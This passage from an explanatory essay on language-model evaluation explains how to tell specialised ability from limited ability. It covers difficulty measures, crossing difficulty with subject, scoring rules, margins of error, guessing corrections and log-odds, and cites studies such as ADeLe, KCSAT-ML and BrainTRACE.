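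The structured model also predicted results on tasks that Kearns held back. Its average error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for a method based on principal components and 3.56 for size alone. But the advantage over principal components was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single task. The most useful lesson is that a routine choice about how to express scores can turn one dominant factor into two large ones and a smaller one, so a percentage such as 72% depends on the statistical method as well as the models.

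### Why correlations need a theory

High correlations between benchmarks can make it hard to claim that any one of them measures a particular ability. Kearns points out that two mathematics benchmarks should correlate more strongly with each other than with a geography quiz. If all three correlate equally, the scores are no evidence of a distinct mathematical ability, as opposed to a general ability to do well on benchmarks.

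Freiesleben argues that researchers should therefore decide how abilities relate before they write a test. Psychologists call such a set of expected relationships a nomological network. His example is the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which puts narrow tasks at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning and working memory in the middle, and a general factor at the top. The theory allows for a general factor without treating all abilities as the same.

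A network should also specify which abilities are unrelated. In Freiesleben's illustration, reasoning should be independent of emotional intelligence, so a reasoning benchmark that also predicted emotional intelligence would measure something broader than intended. Checking any of these relationships requires at least two scores, so a single benchmark isn't enough.

When benchmark results conflict with a theory of human abilities, it is hard to tell why. Freiesleben mentions studies suggesting that some language models reason very well but have very poor working memory. The tests may be faulty, or these abilities may be related differently in language models than in people. He would usually suspect the benchmark first, because benchmark design is still immature. That is reasonable for now, but researchers who always blamed the benchmark could never discover that the theory did not fit language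 models.

The psychologist Denny Borsboom makes the more basic objection that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size". In his view, a test is valid only if the ability it is meant to measure exists and causes the scores. Freiesleben replies that researchers can't yet identify anything inside a language model that corresponds to an ability as broad as reasoning. If such a cause exists, it should produce the expected correlations, so they are worth checking for, even though they can't prove it exists.

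A network also helps testers look for specialisation, because it specifies which other problems a system with the claimed ability should solve.

### When one benchmark is an adequate proxy

One benchmark is often enough to rank ordinary general-purpose models roughly. A company that wants to cut 40 language models to a shortlist of ten can reasonably use a broad test such as MMLU-Pro, provided the test is neither too easy nor too hard for them. The models should resemble those on which researchers measured the correlations between benchmarks, and their developers should not have trained them specifically for the test. A mistake at this stage does little harm, because the company can test the shortlist on its own work.

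A single benchmark is a poor basis for a company's choice between its last two candidate models. The correlations researchers have found between benchmarks leave too much uncertainty, and one model may be stronger in the area that matters to the company.

A single benchmark is also inadequate when the company needs to know how well a model will do, rather than which model will do best. If every model scored 40 points lower in geometry than in algebra, the two scores would correlate perfectly, but the best model might score 90% in algebra and only 50% in geometry.

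The evidence is weakest for a system built or tuned for the benchmark, because the correlations come from models whose developers were trying to improve many abilities at once. Even a perfect score supports only a claim about that kind of problem until someone tests the system on other kinds.

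## How should an evaluation compare performance across difficulty levels?

Testing a system on other kinds of problem reveals little about specialisation if those problems are also harder. A tester can separate the two in six steps:

1. State the claim, including the subjects, the level of difficulty and the conditions.
2. Choose a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the system under test.
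3. Include items at every level of difficulty in every subject.
4. Fix the tools, the budget and the scoring rule.
5. Check that every item has a solution under those conditions.
6. Report the score at every level in every subject, with its uncertainty.

An evaluation should start by stating the claim it will test, because the claim determines the rest of the design. The claim should be specific enough for a result to contradict it, such as "without a calculator, the model solves at least 80% of the algebra and geometry questions that half of school leavers can solve", rather than "the model is good at mathematics".

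### Difficulty from the structure of problems

The simplest way to measure difficulty is to count something in the problem, such as the disks in the Tower of Hanoi or the operations in a sum. A program can generate as many items as the tester wants at each level, and the tester can rank them before anyone attempts them. But counts can be compared only within one kind of problem, since nobody can say how many disks are as hard as a 20-step sum. Counts can also mislead, as when a river crossing puzzle with 100 pairs turned out to be easier than one with five.

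Labels based on the number of reasoning steps can also fail to predict how difficult questions are for a model. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (Pall, 2026) tested twelve language models on 406 questions about Indian financial regulation. Easy questions required one step, medium ones required several clauses or a calculation, and hard ones required several documents or complex arithmetic. These labels predicted actual difficulty for only three of the twelve models.

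The labels may not have matched what makes a question hard for a language model. But the test also had limited power to detect a trend, because on 148 of the questions either all twelve models were right or all were wrong, and only 64 questions were labelled hard. A tester who wants to use such labels should try them on a sample first and check that scores fall as the labelled difficulty rises.

### Difficulty from human results

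Park, Kim and Kim (2026), in *KCSAT-ML*, use the mathematics papers from South Korea's university entrance exam. After each exam, the country's public educational broadcaster collects answers from a large share of the students and publishes the percentage who got each of the harder questions wrong. Park and colleagues found these figures for 339 questions set between 2014 and 2025. They tested a range of models twice, first asking for only the answer and then allowing more reasoning. The pooled results were:

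| Students who got the question wrong | Questions | Models, answer only | Models, more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 50% | 148 | 45.7% | 83.0% |
| 51–75% | 113 | 32.5% | 69.7% |
| 76% or more | 78 | 25.3% | 58.6% |

The models did worse on questions that students found harder, but people and models often find different questions hard. The students' error rate explained 27% of the variation in average model accuracy between questions when the models gave only an answer, and 18% when they reasoned more. The points examiners assigned to each question explained less, at 15% and 5%.

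Human results are therefore good for finding failures that would surprise a person, but a rough guide to how hard a question will be for a model. They also depend on who took the test. The Korean students sat different exams according to their track or chosen subject, so a 50% error rate on one exam may not indicate the same difficulty as 50% on another.

Question format also affects the comparison, because students had five options for 203 of the questions while the models always had to write an answer. If 60% of students chose the right option and those who didn't know guessed at random, only 50% knew the answer. Guessing makes the easiest group look easier than it is, because 111 of its 148 questions were multiple-choice, compared with nine of the 78 hardest. Park and colleagues checked the 136 questions that students had also answered without options and found the same overall pattern.

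They also propose a measure of where extra reasoning helps. For each group of questions, they find the share on which a model has a higher error rate than the students. They then calculate how much reasoning reduces that share among the hardest questions and subtract how much it reduces it among the easiest. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 had almost the same best scores, 94.1% and 93.2%, but GPT-5 scored −4.0 points on this measure and GPT-5.1 scored +18.0.

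Reasoning evidently helped the two models on different questions. But the measure covers only improvement, not the remaining failures, so it doesn't show that either model is specialised. At their best settings, the models failed only about 20 and 23 questions. A list of the easy questions among those failures would be more direct evidence of specialisation.

### Why model results are circular

A third method is to label items as hard if most models fail them. If ten models were trained on very little geometry and fail even simple geometry questions, those questions count as hard. An eleventh model with the same gap then looks general, just as the even-number calculator would if odd factors counted as hard. Leaving the tested model out of the difficulty ranking helps only a little, because the other models may have been trained on similar data and have the same gaps.

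Park and colleagues show that a circular measure can look convincing. Disagreement between models about a question explained 79% of the variation in average accuracy without extra reasoning, and it predicted accuracy better than the students' error rate did. But if a share p of models solve a question, their disagreement depends on p(1 − p), so it comes from the same scores it is supposed to explain. When they took disagreement from one set of runs and accuracy from the other, disagreement explained between 47% and 60% of the variation.

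Model results are still useful for predicting how similar models will do, or for choosing a shorter set of items. Item response theory estimates difficulty in a more refined way, but it is also circular when the answers come from the models under test. To find out whether a failure is due to specialisation, the tester needs a difficulty ranking from a source other than those models.

### Difficulty from rated demands

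In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rate each test item by what it requires rather than by how many test-takers solve it. Their method, ADeLe, uses 18 scales that run from 0, meaning no demand, to 5 and above. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning and attention, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual an item is and how long a competent person would take to complete it.

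In one well-known puzzle, Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the solver has to say where Sally will look. This puzzle might be level 4 for understanding other minds but level 0 for reasoning about quantities.

The scale for time separates long problems from deep ones. An item with ten simple additions is harder than an item with one, because a single slip spoils the answer, but it doesn't require better arithmetic. Zhou and colleagues call this amalgamation.

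The researchers wrote a description and examples for every level, and GPT-4o used these to rate 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks. Five people rated a sample and then worked towards a consensus. GPT-4o's agreement with that consensus averaged 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement.

To measure a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues plot its success rate at each level, using only items on which no other demand is higher. They fit a curve to these rates and take the level at which the model succeeds half the time as its ability. Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of natural science and an average score of 62% on those items. Adding many copies of the hardest items would pull the average below 40%, but the estimated ability would stay at 4.3.

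These ratings also help predict success on individual items. Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and an item demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because the item demands 4 on the second scale and the model has only 2. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program to predict this from the 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess.

The program's predictions were scored by AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen success a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The program averaged 0.84 on items from familiar tasks, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on whole benchmarks it had not seen. A much larger language model, trained on the text of the questions, matched it on familiar tasks but did worse on new ones.

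Microsoft's *ADeLe* reports about 88% accuracy at predicting how models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B will perform on new tasks. This may be a loose description of AUROC, which is not the percentage of predictions that are correct. The 2025 version of the paper gives AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.87 for those two models on familiar tasks, and 0.85 and 0.84 on new ones.

The ratings also showed that many benchmarks cover a narrow range of demands. Three tests of reasoning about time (TempReason, TimeDial and TimeQA) vary too little in difficulty to show where a model's limit lies. A set of Chinese civil service questions, meant to test logic, also requires several other abilities, so a low score doesn't show which ability the model lacks. According to Microsoft, the same model can score above 90% on one reasoning test and below 15% on a more demanding one.

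Rating each item's demands avoids the direct circularity of judging difficulty by model results, but GPT-4o, which assigns the ratings, could make the same mistake on every item of one kind. The scales also need more items at the top. OpenAI's o1, the most accurate of the 15 models tested, still solved many items at level 5, so any ability estimate above 5 is an extrapolation. Social reasoning has only about 300 usable items.

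No single measure of difficulty is reliable enough for every purpose, so a tester should use two if possible. Failure on an item that has a simple structure and that people usually get right is much stronger evidence of specialisation than failure on an item that is easy by only one of these measures.

### Crossing difficulty with subject

Once the levels are fixed, the tester needs items at each level in each subject. Lan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *BrainTRACE*, built an evaluation of this general kind for a task where mistakes could harm patients. It has 7,273 questions about brain scans taken of the same people over time. The questions have five levels, from recognising the type of scan to summarising a whole case, and labels for the evidence each one requires, such as a comparison between dates. GPT-5 had the best overall score among 20 configurations on the main set of short-answer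 questions. Its scores by level were:

| Level | Scores by kind of question | Average, weighted by number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Recognition | Type of scan 88.8%, detection 40.5% | 60.8% |
| 2. One examination | Amount of disease 10.7%, location 40.5%, appearance 39.0% | 32.8% |
| 3. Change between examinations | Measured change 31.5%, new or altered lesions 51.9%, effects on brain structure 58.3% | 45.6% |
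| 4. Course of the disease | Overall course 33.9%, timing 21.7%, response to treatment 49.7% | 30.1% |

At level 5, the best model completed 1.4% of the cases in a separate set of 70, which is a single case.

GPT-5 scored higher on comparing examinations than on describing one, so the levels aren't a simple ranking of difficulty. They follow the stages of a radiologist's work, and a later stage may contain easier questions. The breakdown is still useful, because a hospital that saw only the 88.8% for recognising scans would badly overestimate how well the model judges the amount of disease. But it can't show that the model's ability is specialised until someone shows that the different kinds of question are equally hard, for example by testing radiologists on them.

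*How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (Rayeed, Ma and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a matched comparison. It tested 18 models that read both images and text on counting animals. On images with two to ten animals, the best model gave the exact number 41.7% of the time, less than half its accuracy on the same numbers of everyday objects. Since the quantities are the same, the subject appears to matter. But the gap may arise because animals hide or overlap more than everyday objects do, and human results on both sets of images would help rule that out.

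The benchmark also has easy, medium and hard questions, but these labels mean different things in the naming and recognition parts. A hard naming question involves a rare species, while a hard recognition question involves two animals that look alike. A tester can compare scores across levels within each part, but hard naming questions and hard recognition questions are not matched for difficulty.

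### Budgets, scoring and solvable items

The shape of a difficulty curve can depend on how much reasoning a model is allowed to write out, as it did on PetriBench. Park and colleagues selected the 23 questions that at least 93% of students had got wrong. Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct solved none of them when it had to give only an answer, and nine when it could write out its working. A model a quarter of its size solved six with working. If only the smaller model were allowed to write out its working, it would look more capable than the larger one.

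A bigger reasoning budget can also lower a model's score. GPT-OSS-120B scored 74.9% at its low setting and 67.6% with more reasoning. On one question that 62% of students got right, it was correct at the low setting but wrong in all five attempts with more reasoning. The tester should therefore state the setting when making a claim, and try more than one if users can choose.

The scoring rule needs the same care. Pall compared strict text matching with judgments by another language model. Strict matching could reject "19,000 crore" because the answer key said "Rs. 19,000 crore". DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B came last under strict matching, but the judging model accepted 93.9% of the answers that strict matching had rejected. If harder questions have longer answers that can be written in more ways, scores under strict matching will fall as difficulty rises, even where the model solved the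 problem.

Testers can compare two scoring methods at each difficulty level. Park and colleagues used a language model as the judge and checked it against simple rules on questions with whole-number answers. The two methods agreed 99.3% of the time when the rules could find a final answer.

The tester also has to show that the items can be solved, unlike some of the river crossings in Apple's test. A person or program should solve each item with the same information and tools as the model. For open-ended problems, two experts should at least agree on the answer.

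Keeping only the items that models solve would be a mistake, because those items tend to be easier. Pan and Pan (2026) measured a similar effect in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*. They edited a step in a model's written reasoning and checked whether the final answer changed as it should. The success rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on arithmetic problems that the model had originally answered correctly than on all 1,000 problems. Differences in the number of operations accounted for 43% of that gap.

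### How many items each level needs

Dividing a benchmark into levels leaves fewer items in each, so every score becomes less certain. If a model solves a share p of n independent items, the approximate 95% margin is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The margin is largest when p is 50%:

| Items per level | Margin for one score | Margin for the difference between two levels |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±18 points | ±25 points |
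| 100 | ±10 points | ±14 points |
| 400 | ±5 points | ±7 points |

With 30 items per level, a fall in accuracy from 60% to 40% could easily be due to chance. For the 78 hardest Korean questions, the margin of error is about ±11 points.

This formula fails for scores near 0% or 100%. If a model solves 30 items out of 30, the formula gives a margin of zero, although the model might well fail the next item. The Wilson interval works better for small samples, and here it gives a range from 89% to 100%. Pall used it for a person who answered 48 of 60 questions correctly, a score of 80% with a range from 68.2% to 88.2%.

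Related questions also provide less information than independent ones. Pall's 406 questions came from 34 documents, with 63 from a single document. A model that misunderstood that document could fail many questions for the same reason, so the true margin is wider than the formula gives.

Repeated runs measure how much a score varies when the same questions are asked again. When Park and colleagues ran 76 configurations five times each, the standard deviation of the overall score was typically 1.4 points. Repeats show whether a failure was a slip, but asking 30 questions ten times each doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from having only 30 questions.

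### Correcting for guessing

Levels with different answer formats are not comparable until the tester allows for guessing:

corrected score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

A model that scores 40% on questions with four options and 60% on yes-or-no questions has a score of 20% on both after correcting for guessing. A negative corrected score means the model did worse than chance. For example, a raw score of 33.0% becomes −6.0% if guessing would earn 36.8%.

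Scores below chance can reveal a consistently wrong method. Rayeed and colleagues showed models two photographs and asked whether they were of the same animal. In the hardest pairs, different animals looked alike and photographs of the same animal looked different. Seventeen of the 18 models scored below chance on these pairs, probably because they judged by overall appearance instead of by the markings that identify an individual.

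Random guessing is also too low a baseline if some answers are more common than others. Rayeed and colleagues compared models with a rule that doesn't use the image. When the task was to measure part of a specimen, 15 of the 18 models did no better than a rule that gave the same number every time.

The brain scan results may have a similar problem. One weak model, Janus-Pro-7B, scored about 1% at recognising the type of scan and at judging the amount of disease, but 44.8% on questions about new or altered lesions. This suggests that a model can often get the lesion questions right by repeating one answer. If doing so earned 45%, GPT-5's score of 51.9% would fall to about 13% after correcting for it.

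### Comparing falls in performance

Suppose one model's score drops from 95% on easy items to 80% on hard ones, and another's drops from 70% to 35%. Comparing the drops of 15 and 35 points can understate how much the harder items affected the first model, because it started near the ceiling, where even a considerable increase in difficulty takes away few points.

Log-odds correct for this. They are the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

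log-odds = ln(p/(1 − p))

The first model falls by 1.56, from 2.94 to 1.39, and the second falls by 1.47, from 0.85 to −0.62. On this scale, the harder items affected the two models almost equally, as the formula from item response theory predicts for two models of different ability given the same items.

How much a specialist's lead appears to grow with difficulty depends on the scale used to measure it. Rayeed and colleagues report that general-purpose models score 73.1% at naming an animal's class (mammal or bird, for example), while BioCLIP-2, a system built for biology, scores 87.4%. For full scientific names, which require finer distinctions, the scores are 26.9% and 54.4%. BioCLIP-2's lead nearly doubles in percentage points, from 14.3 to 27.5, but grows by only a quarter in log-odds, from 0.94 to 1.18.

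If guessing can earn marks, the tester should correct for it before converting scores to log-odds. Near 0% and 100%, one extra mistake can change the log-odds greatly. Log-odds don't replace the raw scores, because failures affect users. In the example above, the first model's failure rate quadruples from 5% to 20%, while the second's roughly doubles from 30% to 65%.

### A model report

A report based on this procedure might start with the conditions. The model and all the results here are invented:

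| Condition | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Solves at least 80% of algebra and geometry questions of medium difficulty |
| Source of difficulty | Success rates of 2,000 school leavers who took all the questions |
| Items | 100 new questions per level in each subject, with four options each |
| Tools and budget | No calculator, high reasoning effort, at most 30,000 tokens |
| Scoring | Exact match on the chosen option, one attempt |
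| Solvability | Two teachers solved every question independently |

The results then go in a second table:

| Subject | Students who solved the questions | Raw score | 95% range | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 80–90% (easy) | 97% | 92–99% | 96% |
| Algebra | 50–60% (medium) | 85% | 77–91% | 80% |
| Algebra | 20–30% (hard) | 55% | 45–64% | 40% |
| Geometry | 80–90% (easy) | 61% | 51–70% | 48% |
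| Geometry | 50–60% (medium) | 55% | 45–64% | 40% |
| Geometry | 20–30% (hard) | 46% | 37–56% | 28% |

Readers can learn almost nothing about this model from its average score of 66.5%. In algebra it does well until the questions get hard, so its capability there has a limit. In geometry it fails many questions that students find no harder than the algebra it solves, so it is specialised in algebra. The claim is false for geometry. The algebra score is above 80%, but its range extends below 80%, so the tester would need more questions to be confident.

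### Costs

This small report already needs 600 questions. Reducing the margin of error to about five points would take 400 questions per level in each subject, or 2,400 in total. Running each of those five times would mean 12,000 answers. Adding a third subject would raise both totals by half. For a model that reasons at length or plays a long game, the computing alone may be expensive.

Preparing the questions may cost even more, because experts have to write them, check them and keep them private, and human difficulty ratings require many test takers. ADeLe avoids some of this expense by using a language model to rate existing items. Zhou and colleagues also found that removing most of the redundant items gave nearly the same ability profiles. A tester can save more by first running a few items at every level, then adding items around the levels where the score starts to fall. The test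 still needs its easy items, because failures on them are the best evidence of specialisation.

Difficulty scales also become less useful as models improve. Gemini 3 Pro has already scored 99.4% on the Korean questions, which leaves about two failures out of 339. Each year's exam supplies new questions with new human results, and models released before the exam can't have trained on them. But the exam will stay at a level suitable for school leavers, so it can reveal gaps in a stronger model without showing the limit of its ability.
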